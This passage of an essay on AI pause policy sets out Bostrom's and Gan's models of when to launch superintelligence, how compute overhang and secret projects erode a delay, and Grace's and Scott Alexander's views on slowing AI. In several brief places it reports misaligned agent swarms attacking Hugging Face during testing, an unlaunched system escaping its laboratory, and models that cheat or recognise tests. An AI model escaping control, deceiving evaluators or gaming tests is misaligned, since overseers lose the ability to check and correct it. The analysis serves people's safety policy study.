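| 100% a year | 3 years | 1% | 96% |

(The rates are continuous, so at 100% a year the risk falls by 63% in the first year, not to zero.)

If a year of research removes 2% of the launch risk (k = 2%), waiting a year lowers that risk by about 0.4 percentage points but adds 0.8 points of risk from other dangers, so total risk rises. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if k is above 4%. Above that level, the best wait is longest when research is fairly slow, because fast research soon makes the launch safe. Two people who agree that AI is 20% likely to cause a catastrophe can therefore disagree about whether to wait at all if they estimate k differently.

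Under this rule, competition also affects how long to wait. Suppose k is 10% but careless rivals raise h to 5%. The authority should then launch at once, which is the usual argument for racing. If an agreement restrains the rivals and brings h back to 1%, the authority should wait almost eight years.

This rule counts only survival. A year without a catastrophe counts as no loss, even though people die that year of diseases that a well-aligned AI might have cured.

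### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom (2026) focuses on those deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He rejects the common comparison of AI development to Russian roulette and instead compares it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. Amodei has a personal reason to feel the harm of delay, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

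Bostrom adopts a "person-affecting" perspective, in which only the interests of people who already exist matter. The harm of human extinction would then include the deaths of everyone alive, but not the loss of future generations.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

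(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x can be as high as 97%. If AI raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

He then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. His formula is almost the same as the rule above, with ordinary mortality in place of h. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year, and 1,400 years to 0.07%. The best moment to launch is when

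R = (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + k).

This table gives some of the resulting waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the version of the paper that Bostrom posted on the forum LessWrong. The columns show the share of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year.

| Initial risk | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
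| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait depends on how people value a longer life. In the eight-month case, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% annually makes the distant centuries matter less and lengthens the best wait to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. If each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, the best wait is about 13 months. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, so they should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable.

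The annual death rate of 2.5% is high for a short wait. Bostrom chose it to match an average of 40 remaining years, but most people alive today will die towards the end of that period. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With that rate in the formula, the eight-month wait becomes roughly a decade. So even someone who accepts his ethics could favour a much longer delay than his table suggests.

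### Hurrying to the system, then pausing

In a more elaborate model, Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launch. He suspects that people have little control over the length of Phase 1, because it depends largely on technical difficulty and competitive investment. Company leaders or governments might have more control over Phase 2.

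Bostrom also expects safety research to go faster in Phase 2. Before AGI exists, researchers can study weaker systems, develop theories and devise methods that seem likely to work on stronger ones, but they can't test them on the system that matters. Once AGI exists, they can examine it directly, run it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the faster progress a "safety windfall". It doesn't last, because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

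In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and researchers reduce the risk by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts nine months. If it starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 16 months, and the launch still carries a risk of about 20%.

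Bostrom also works out what people should do if they can shorten Phase 1. In the 50% case, they should skip it entirely, reach AGI as soon as possible and then pause for the same 16 months. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The result is unwelcome for someone who hopes to postpone the capability deadline, because the strategy would bring dangerous AI closer.

But the strategy assumes that a finished AGI poses little danger while it stays in the laboratory. Bostrom considers a world that becomes riskier when AGI arrives, for instance because weaker AI spreads biological weapons. If the death rate doubles at that point, the nine-month pause shrinks to less than four months. But he doesn't model the chance that the unlaunched system escapes, a kind of failure that worries Amodei. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents, as misaligned as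 those that attacked Hugging Face while being tested, could take over the entire internet. If an AI can cause a catastrophe from inside a laboratory, the capability deadline falls at the start of Phase 2, before the best research begins.

In Bostrom's last refinement, developers don't know at first how dangerous the system is, but learn by testing it each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. In the five-year scenario above, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the risk rises from 15% to 17%. The best plan therefore has no fixed date. Developers launch after good results and wait after bad ones, as they would under a rule that lasts until a safeguard is ready.

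### Objections to counting only people alive today

Readers on LessWrong disagreed sharply with Bostrom, mostly about whose interests he had counted. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want things that a calculation of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. He said that in the surgery comparison, a social planner decided when to operate, without regard to the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that he didn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it could be part of a more plausible view. He added that people who care about their children may want a longer wait, but those who care about their ageing parents may want a shorter one.

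Another critic, who writes as habryka, thought the paper's ethical assumption had determined the answer before the modelling began. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also objected that the paper presents the surgery comparison as fact, when it follows only if one accepts the paper's ethics.

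Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now, so a person-affecting view describes their behaviour less badly than the alternative. According to habryka, this proves only that people care less about future generations, not that they would be indifferent to extinction if everyone alive died happy. The distinction matters because even modest concern for the future greatly changes the result.

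One reader tested this by rerunning the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the eight-month case, the wait grew to 11 years. By then the launch risk would have fallen from about 19% to 6%, and people would still expect to live another 1,008 years. If they would give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table. (The same reader found a mistake in the table. With an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the wait should be about 31 years instead of 14.)

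Another objection draws on a footnote in which Bostrom treats the risk as the share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than the certain death of 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing a technology to develop.

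Other readers worried about what happens after a successful launch. One said the rich might keep life extension for themselves, so average life expectancy would hardly rise. Another feared that the powerful would align AI to themselves and dominate everyone else permanently, which could be worse than death for many people. Several wanted more attention to ways of living longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that this progress has been slow so far.

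### If future generations count

Someone who wants humanity to survive for its own sake can use the original waiting rule with a different h. A death from cancer during the wait is a loss, but it doesn't bring humanity closer to extinction, so h should include only dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future. Suppose these dangers amount to 0.1% a year (an invented figure), R starts at 20%, and k is 10%. The best wait is then 30 years, and the launch risk at the end is 1%. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% as h, the best wait is less than a year.

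In his new paper, Bostrom notes that Damon Binder published a model in 2021 that weighs safety progress against background risk in much the same way. In 2003, Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction, since a good future might last so long that a late start would hardly matter. He has left a full analysis of AI timing from this perspective for later work.

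A 30-year wait makes sense only if the world can safely sustain it. If there is a 5% chance each year that a reckless developer launches a disastrous AI, even someone who cares about future generations should launch immediately, at least with these values for R and k. So in the longer run, people's ethics may matter less than whether they can restrain every developer.

### Danger from having a model and from improving it

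Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the danger that builds up before any final launch, in the period between the Automated Coder and an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. Following an example from the AI Futures Project, he assumes that this period would take 18 months if companies went at full speed, with a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI.

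Gan divides the danger in two, using a distinction that Bostrom drew in 2014:

- state hazard accrues for every month that a model of a given capability exists, because each month brings more chances for it to act against its developers' intentions;
- step hazard accrues with each advance in capability, because developers are training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

Slowing down, by itself, makes a catastrophe more likely, because spreading the same steps over more months adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Suppose that companies must take ten steps, each with a hazard of 0.02, and that having the models around adds 0.01 a month. At one step a month, the total hazard is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which gives a 26% probability of catastrophe (1 − e^(−0.3)). At one step every two months, the total hazard is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the probability rises to 33%.

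The delay helps only if safety research makes the models less dangerous in the meantime. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock, S, which reduces both kinds of hazard:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Each time researchers add 0.69 to S, they halve the hazard. Because S is a stock, a method they discover on an early model also protects all later ones. In the ten-step example, if research during the slower schedule halved the hazard at every step, H would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 18%.

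### Learning first and catching up later

Gan's main proposal relies on the growth of compute. In his scenario, a company at full speed spends half its compute on making models more capable, 45% on customers and 5% on safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months. Suppose it starts with 100 units and uses 50 for capability research. A year later it has 400 units, so the same 50 units are only 12.5% of the total.

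A company that starts a year late can therefore follow exactly the same path with a much smaller share of its compute, because at each stage it does the same research with the same number of chips. Gan calls this the replay identity. The company can use the rest of its compute for safety research throughout the second attempt.

He calls the resulting policy "learn-then-replay". For 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and leaves its best model as it is. It then resumes development and reaches every milestone exactly a year late, so the whole process takes 30 months instead of 18. In his scenario, three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months, so spending an extra year with the weakest model adds little risk, and the company can use what it learned when it reaches the strongest models.

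Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both that no milestone will be more than 12 months late and that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling, which he sets at about 0.049 for three companies together. Without any safety research, the existence of the final model alone would carry a hazard 57 times that ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. If a company used all its compute for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research turned out to be less than 57% as productive as Gan's central estimate, no policy could meet both limits.

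Learn-then-replay needs slightly more, because the company must also develop its models. Both promises hold if research is at least 69% as productive as the central estimate. This is the plan's productivity bound, the lowest productivity at which the regulator can still give the guarantee. The table compares the results.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Probability of catastrophe | Loss of services over five years |
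|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Central estimate | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay with all spare compute on safety | 69% of central estimate | 8% | 13% |
| The same | Central estimate | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then replay and serve customers as well | Central estimate | 8% | 4.1% |

The loss of services is what customers give up by getting less compute and getting better models later. Customers of a company that follows the 12-month version get nothing for 30 months. The loss over five years is only 13% because compute and quality grow so much that most of the value comes in the later years. Even under the version with the smaller loss, customers go without about half the services they would have had in the first two years.

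### Judgments behind the numbers

Gan's figures don't show that a year's delay would cut the risk from 75% to 8%, though that would be a very good result for a year's delay. He calls them judgments, not estimates. The AI Futures Project judged that the risk is 75% at full speed and would be about 40% if outside assessors limited what each company could do. Gan treated the second policy as a 12-month pause and calculated that, for that judgment to hold, each month of ordinary safety research has to remove 8.3% of all later danger.

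The model starts from an opinion about how much a year of safety research is worth. As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured how much that research reduces the hazard. If the reduction is zero, his equations give a very different result. A rule that reserves most compute for customers and safety would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would spend longer with dangerous models and learn nothing from the wait.

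The starting risk is uncertain too. The group Samotsvety Forecasting put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%. Gan reran the scenario with lower risks and found that the required productivity stayed the same, but only because he lowered the ceiling in proportion. If the starting risk is small, a year's delay would still save far fewer lives.

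Two other assumptions favour learn-then-replay. Gan assumes lessons from the first model protect the last one just as well. If half the knowledge became useless as AI advanced, the policy would need research to be more productive than his central estimate. He also assumes compute keeps doubling whatever the company does. But companies pay for chips with money from customers and investors, and few investors would finance a 32-fold increase in compute at a company that planned to serve nobody for two and a half years. If its compute grew more slowly, replaying the old path would take a larger share of it. The version that still gives customers some compute during the replay is more realistic in this respect, although it too begins with 7.5 months of no service.

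### Whether time becomes safety

Both models depend on the claim that researchers can make AI safer if they have longer to work on it. Amodei thinks this was false until recently. When people called for a pause in 2023, he wondered what anyone would do with the extra time. The AI models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way, so he thought studying them for alignment problems was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now considers AI models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong. He believes another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

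Amodei had a financial reason to think a pause was pointless, because his company was building frontier models in 2023 and would have lost money. But others also think alignment research depends on capable models, which is why Bostrom favours pausing late. For example, a company can't test a defence against deception on a model that never deceives anyone.

Researchers would still have today's models if stronger ones were delayed. If those models are as informative as Amodei says, researchers could spend years learning from them without needing anything more capable. Alignment research's dependence on capable models is therefore a weak argument against pausing now, although it is a good argument against pausing too early.

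Much of the preparation for dangerous AI also doesn't require stronger models. Researchers can work on theory and on alignment methods that should carry over to later systems. Companies can protect their models from theft. Governments can train inspectors, pass laws and negotiate agreements. METR's evaluators began work inside Anthropic only in October 2026, and they could have begun three years earlier if the company had wanted them. So Amodei's question had a reasonable answer even in 2023, though it had more to do with institutions than with alignment research.

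The events of 2026 support both optimism and doubt about how quickly researchers can reduce the danger. AI agents now do a great deal of technical work at the leading companies, and alignment researchers can use them as well as anyone. But the agents are still much better at routine work than at inventing new methods. They could speed up alignment considerably if it mostly needs careful experiments, but will help much less for now if it needs new ideas.

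Better models may also make the remaining work harder. Christiano warns that they may cheat more cleverly, and Pachocki expects them to recognise tests more easily. In Gan's terms, old knowledge would then lose value while new knowledge accumulated, so a year of diligent research could leave the next model no safer than the last.

Gan regards Amodei's confidence in today's models as a reason for optimism, but not as a figure a regulator can rely on. Researchers could start to produce such a figure by recording how much a new method reduces deception or other misconduct in one generation of models, how much work it took, and whether it still works in the next. These records wouldn't directly measure the chance of a catastrophe, but they could help estimate how fast safety improves. In the example at the start, the best wait was zero with safety progress of 2% a year and almost eight years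 with progress of 10%, and nobody can yet say which rate is closer to the truth.

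## How a delay can be lost again

Even if AI companies stop for a year and researchers use the time well, AI may reach the dangerous level less than a year late, because progress can speed up once the pause ends. Other developers may also carry on during the pause, openly or in secret, and governments may lose patience before the research is done.

### How computing power builds up during a pause

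A compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and permits a rapid jump when the pause ends. Suppose a company is about to start a 12-month training run when a one-year pause begins. The chips it has already ordered keep arriving. If its compute doubles every six months, it has four times as much when the pause ends, and the run takes three months instead of 12. If its researchers have also found a way to halve the computation the run needs, the run takes six weeks. The model, originally due at the end of the year, then arrives only six weeks late.

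During a pause, the company can use its training chips to serve customers and switch them back later. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic also reports that it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before using it. Deliveries would therefore continue through a short pause, but in a longer one, companies with nothing to train would probably order fewer chips.

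Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, is among those who have raised the overhang as an objection to slowing AI down. With steady progress, people have some time at each level of capability to notice and correct problems. After a pause, they may have to deal with several levels in quick succession, and with the most dangerous models. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and he lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that compute left unused during an international agreement could make progress very fast once the agreement ends.

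Whether a pause creates an overhang depends on what it stops. A ban on large training runs creates one if factories keep making chips and companies keep installing them. A limit on chip production or installation does not, because companies have to build new capacity after the limit ends. A slump in investment does not create one either, for the same reason. Better algorithms can still accumulate under a limit on chips, though, and companies can apply them as soon as they may train again. The MIRI team's draft agreement would close this gap by also banning some research.

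Anthropic's six-week postponement does not affect its chip supply, so it could cause a small overhang. If the company's compute doubles every six months, it would restart with about 17% more than it had when it stopped.

### How much of the delay survives

Gan has calculated how much time a company would win back in his 18-month scenario, which starts with the Automated Coder. Compute doubles every six months, but four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so growth in compute doubles research speed once a year. If a company pauses for p months at the start and then returns to its usual share of compute for research, it reaches the final milestone in month t, where

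2^(t/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(p/12) − 1.

The last two terms represent the research the company missed and has to make up. For a 12-month pause, the right side is about 3.83, so t is 23.2 months instead of 18, and the final milestone is delayed by only 5.2 months. The same formula gives the delay for pauses of other lengths.

| Length of pause | Delay to the final milestone | Time from restart to the final milestone |
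|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 14.4 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 24 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 36 months | 21.6 months | 3.6 months |

A company can't make up more time than the rest of development would have taken without the pause, which is 18 months here. A long pause therefore keeps a larger share of its delay than a short one. But it also speeds up the development that follows. After a three-year pause, AI would pass through the whole range in under four months.

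Earlier milestones are delayed more, because the company has had less time to catch up. After a one-year pause, the first advance comes a full year late, and a milestone originally due in month 12 comes seven months late. If AI becomes dangerous soon after the Automated Coder milestone, a pause at that milestone delays the capability deadline by most of the pause's length.

Growing compute also shortens the delay from a partial slowdown. In his paper on compute allocation, Gan supposes that a company halves the share of compute it gives to capability research, from 50% to 25%. Because of diminishing returns, research at first still runs at about 71% of its former speed. The company would finish 7.5 months late if compute stayed constant, but 4.1 months late if compute doubled every six months, because it would do the later work when chips are more plentiful.

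However, companies won't necessarily catch up. Under Gan's learn-then-replay policy, a company stays exactly a year behind schedule. A regulator could require this, but it would have to keep restricting the company after the pause had formally ended, when the company would own four times as many chips and have strong commercial reasons to use them.

Compute might not keep doubling as Gan assumes. If a pause discouraged investors, there would be fewer new chips and less catching up. A rule that limited only the share of compute used for research could instead lead a company to buy more chips to regain its old speed.

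A regulator could also improve safety without delaying anything. Gan considers a company that keeps its capability research unchanged and takes the extra compute for safety from customers, mostly in the early months. If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers that probability by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss of services. These figures rest on the same unmeasured judgment about the value of safety research as his other results, but the safety gain doesn't depend on a delay that a later burst of progress could cancel.

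### Whether catching up makes AI more dangerous

In Gan's scenario, a rush after a pause can be safer than steady progress, because the company spends less time exposed to its most dangerous models.

To isolate this effect, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start then adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the company spends an extra year with its weakest model. Faster progress afterwards removes 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. If the company did not catch up, the same pause would only increase the hazard.

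The result reverses when the pause comes late. The pause still avoids roughly the same amount of risk, but the company spends the year with a more dangerous model. The two effects are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and any later pause raises the total risk. If development takes 36 months instead of 18, the turning point is month 30. Both dates depend on Gan's assumption that the danger rises steeply with capability. If every model were equally dangerous per month, even an early pause would raise the risk, because it would lengthen the whole period.

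The calculation also assumes that each advance in capability carries the same danger however quickly a company makes it. In the earlier ten-step example, the total hazard at one step a month was 0.3, with 0.2 from the steps and 0.1 from the models. If a company catching up takes two steps a month, the steps still add 0.2 but the models add only 0.05, so the total falls to 0.25. But if doubling the speed also doubles the danger of each step, the total rises to 0.45. That means a 36% chance of catastrophe, compared with 26% at one step a month.

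Gan acknowledges that faster catching up could add risk in this way. There is some reason to expect this, because evaluators need time to test a model, and a company in a hurry may start training the next one before they finish. An overhang would then cause the harm its critics fear, though nobody has measured how much the danger of an advance depends on its speed.

If safety research works, catching up has another drawback, because it leaves less time for that research between one advance and the next. In a rough comparison based on Gan's results, the risk falls from 75% to 15% if a company moves its research compute to safety for a year and then repeats its original path. If it starts the pause six weeks later and catches up afterwards, the risk falls to 20%, so the pause still removes most of the risk in his scenario, even with the overhang.

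Some researchers, including Bostrom in his argument for pausing late, expect the last months before dangerous AI to be the most useful for safety work. If developers catch up after an early pause, that period gets shorter. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start cuts the company's final stage from three months to about 2.2. Safety researchers lose 25 days with the strongest models but gain about six months before that stage begins. Counting only research time, the pause leaves them worse off only if a month with the strongest models is worth more than seven earlier months.

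### When other developers carry on

A delay can also shrink if development moves elsewhere. If a law covers only frontier companies, as Amodei proposes, their researchers may leave for firms it doesn't cover, and those firms may rent the chips that the larger companies no longer need for training. An exemption for military work could draw researchers and chips into secret programmes. Whoever takes over the work may be less careful than the companies that stopped.

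*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the case in which a leading country slows down and a follower doesn't. The follower starts six months behind, and its safety knowledge grows half as fast. It can still take 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because much of its progress comes from borrowing the leader's ideas, and fewer are left to borrow as the gap closes. The model matches these two judgments, which come from the AI Futures Project, only if 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from such borrowing. Nobody has measured that share directly.

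If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%, and most of that risk comes from the leader's models. The table shows what happens if the leader adopts various restrictions while the follower keeps racing.

| What the leader does | Probability of catastrophe | Part that comes from the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 13% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 10% |
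| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 31% |
| Always uses older models for its research | 87% | 36% |
| Stays below a monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 47% |

The last two rules would make the leader's AI safer if it had no rival. With a rival, they raise the total risk because they slow the leader mainly near the end, when its models are already dangerous. That gives the follower time to build models that are almost as capable, but with less safety knowledge. An early pause avoids most of this problem. Displacement therefore changes which rules are worth having, but it doesn't make every slowdown futile.

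These results depend heavily on what happens when the first country finishes. Gan assumes that the first country's AI then ends the danger from both countries, perhaps by defending everyone against the follower's AI. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until it too reaches the final milestone, the 12-month pause leaves a 94% risk, compared with 99% in a race.

If better security halved the rate at which the follower acquires the leader's ideas, the follower would take 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. Halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity, as chip controls might, would lengthen the catch-up time only to 13.3 months. These estimates don't account for what either policy would cost or how likely it is to work.

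### Secret projects and the time to answer them

An agreement that binds both countries would stop the follower from racing openly, but the follower could still cheat by running a secret project. The leader would then need to discover the project and restart its own research before the follower overtook it. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, faces this problem. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited centres.

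During such a pause the gap in capability stays the same, but compute keeps growing. If compute doubles every six months, a sixteenth of a country's chips after two years provides as much computing power as all of its chips did at the start. A secret project can therefore go faster the later it begins. In Gan's pause, a project begun at the start would take 12 months to catch the leader, while one begun two years later would take 5.7 months.

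Gan then asks how long two governments would go on paying for enough inspection to prevent cheating. He scores the outcomes for each government:

- 2.5 if both pause;
- 1.0 if both race;
- 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it.

If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, the other restarts and both race. If the chance of that is q, cheating is worth 1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q), which is less than 2.5 when q is above about 32%.

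Inspectors have a constant chance each month of finding a secret project. The less time they have, the higher that chance has to be, and the more the inspections cost. Pausing is worth 1.5 more to each government than racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for inspection.

| Months into the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
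| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9. Gan calls this the last supportable review date, meaning the last time the two governments could review the agreement and both still prefer to continue. The date is not a prediction of how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the scores and the cost of inspection himself, and he says there is no evidence for how much countries would gain from survival or from controlling AI.

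Changing those choices moves the date a long way:

| Change | Last supportable review date |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | No agreement at all |
| The other side needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |

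Countries with similar resources would find an agreement harder to keep. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but remained six months behind, a secret project at the start would catch up in 4.4 months. The two could never agree to pause at the original cost of inspection, but they could if inspection cost half as much.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. For most of his results, Gan assumes that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. If governments instead accept his simulation's estimate of 80%, the leader would rather let a cheat overtake it than race. The follower knows this, so inspection can't deter it. The threat starts to work after about six months of safety research, when a race has become safe enough, and in this case the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

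The model may overstate the benefit of cheating because it counts overtaking the leader during the pause as a decisive gain. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader but still doesn't finish first, because the leader has far more compute when it restarts. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance as a way to threaten the leader.

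The agreement weakens over time only because compute keeps growing. If the agreement also limited the number of chips each country could install, a secret project would need as long to catch up in the third year as in the first. A limit on chips would prevent an overhang and give inspectors more time, provided they could find hidden factories and stockpiles.

### When support runs out

Extending a pause may also bring less benefit the longer it lasts. Gan estimates the probability of catastrophe after pauses of different lengths, assuming that both countries comply and that the first to finish ends the danger. The probability falls from 80% in a race to 27% after a 12-month pause, 7% after 24 months, 2.3% after 36 and 1.5% after 48. The second year therefore removes 20 percentage points of risk, while the fourth removes less than one. If development takes 36 months instead of 18, the risk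 after a 36-month pause is still 10.3%, so a fourth year might be easier to justify.

Governments and voters would see the products and medical advances they had gone without, but not these percentages or any catastrophe the pause had prevented. Companies would have more and more chips that they could use for training if the rules changed, so each month they would have more reason to lobby for an early restart. A pause that began well before AI was dangerous could also make people less willing to accept another one later.

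How a pause ends therefore matters as much as its planned length. If it collapses halfway through, companies restart with the extra chips but without the safeguards that researchers were supposed to develop. For a long agreement, Gan suggests scheduling an earlier restart or requiring inspectors to detect violations faster as the pause goes on. Plan A's five-year pause would be more than three times as long as a pause could last in his main example, so it would need much cheaper inspection or other ways to make cheating less attractive to the two countries.

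## Whether safety advocates treat timelines as fate

The AI Futures Project, which devised Plan A, also publishes some of the shortest timelines in the field, so at least some people who expect dangerous AI soon are trying to postpone it. Yet critics regularly accuse safety advocates of fatalism, of treating the arrival of dangerous AI as if it did not depend on what people do.

Critics who say safety advocates treat timelines as fate mean different things. Some think advocates believe that nobody can change the deadline. Others think advocates know it can change but have never seriously considered changing it. Another complaint is that if everyone talks about planning for superintelligence, the public debates how to prepare for it and never whether to build it. The most serious accusation is that warnings of imminent AI bring the deadline closer by attracting money and rivals.

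### What Grace heard in 2022

Grace accused her own community of neglect. Over many months, she had asked people who feared extinction from AI why they didn't try to slow its development. She collected their reasons and answered them.

| Reason for not trying | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| A delay would last a few years, and then AI would kill everyone anyway | Research, diplomacy and public opinion can change a great deal in a few years, and regulation often slows a technology for longer than that |
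| Campaigners would have to persuade a vast number of people | She had never had trouble discussing the danger with strangers, and persuading the ten most important company leaders might be enough |
| Regulators don't understand AI | People need much less understanding to obstruct an activity than to make it go well |
| A campaign would betray friends at the AI companies | Many of those researchers share the fear, and they have no right to endanger the world |
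| People would lose the benefits of AI | A halt probably wouldn't last for ever, and narrower AI could still help medicine |
| AI is safer if it advances quickly now | This might be true, but she knew of no decisive analysis |

She also suspected people of motives they would be less keen to defend. Some hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Others found the puzzle of building a mind too interesting to give up, or hated to look like Luddites. She also noticed a habit of treating any force, however weak, as overwhelming, which led people to count a temporary delay as no delay.

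Grace quotes two passages from 2022 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, reasons this way. He expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. If all the powerful developers held back together, he wrote, that "just delays this time limit – it does not lift it", unless progress in hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth. So he thought people could move the date, but not far enough. In the example from the first section, two extra years let researchers finish their six units of work, but Yudkowsky thought far more work remained.

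Grace said her evidence was her own experience of one corner of a large safety community, and she allowed that people in Washington might talk differently. She also reported that many people tried to avoid speeding AI up, which they would have had no reason to do if they thought its arrival date was fixed. Some planned to coordinate a slowdown later, close to deployment. Her essay is therefore good evidence that people around her neglected the option of slowing AI in 2022, but it is also evidence that they did not think slowing it was impossible in principle.

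Grace's guess about the effect of persuading the ten most important leaders has since been partly tested. After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. They would make up a good part of any such list, yet the latest measurements of AI progress show no slowdown. It is still early, and these leaders agreed to something milder than a halt, but persuading them seems to achieve less than Grace guessed. She had warned that she had little evidence for the guess.

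### Why Scott Alexander advised caution

Four months before Grace published her essay, the blogger Scott Alexander explained why most people in the AI safety movement left AI companies alone. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022), he asked readers to imagine oil executives and environmental activists as friends who go to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like this, that readers asked him about it more than about anything else in the field, and that people in the movement often asked themselves about it too. So by 2022 some people had considered opposing the companies and decided against it, which Grace's account of a near-taboo tends to obscure.

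Alexander's main argument was that a campaign would mostly restrain the more careful companies, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and hand the lead to less careful ones. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and he conceded that if the choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might transform alignment research.

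Whether a delay reduces risk enough to be worthwhile depends on its length. Suppose a careful company's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives in 2040, and a careless company's AI would have a 40% chance in the same year. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the careless company's risk falls to 26% by 2044, which is still higher than the careful company's. After seven years it falls to 19%, slightly below the careful company's, and after thirty years it is below 2%. Someone who makes this comparison can't be treating the date as fixed, because the calculation compares the risks of different arrival dates.

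Alexander also feared that safety advocates would lose their alliance with the AI companies, which paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. If advocates fought the companies, AI researchers might come to see them as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He was more open to measures that would slow everyone, such as rules that large companies might welcome because they would keep smaller rivals out. A treaty with China sounded very hard to him, but he conceded the point when people who worked on AI policy asked whether it was harder than solving alignment.

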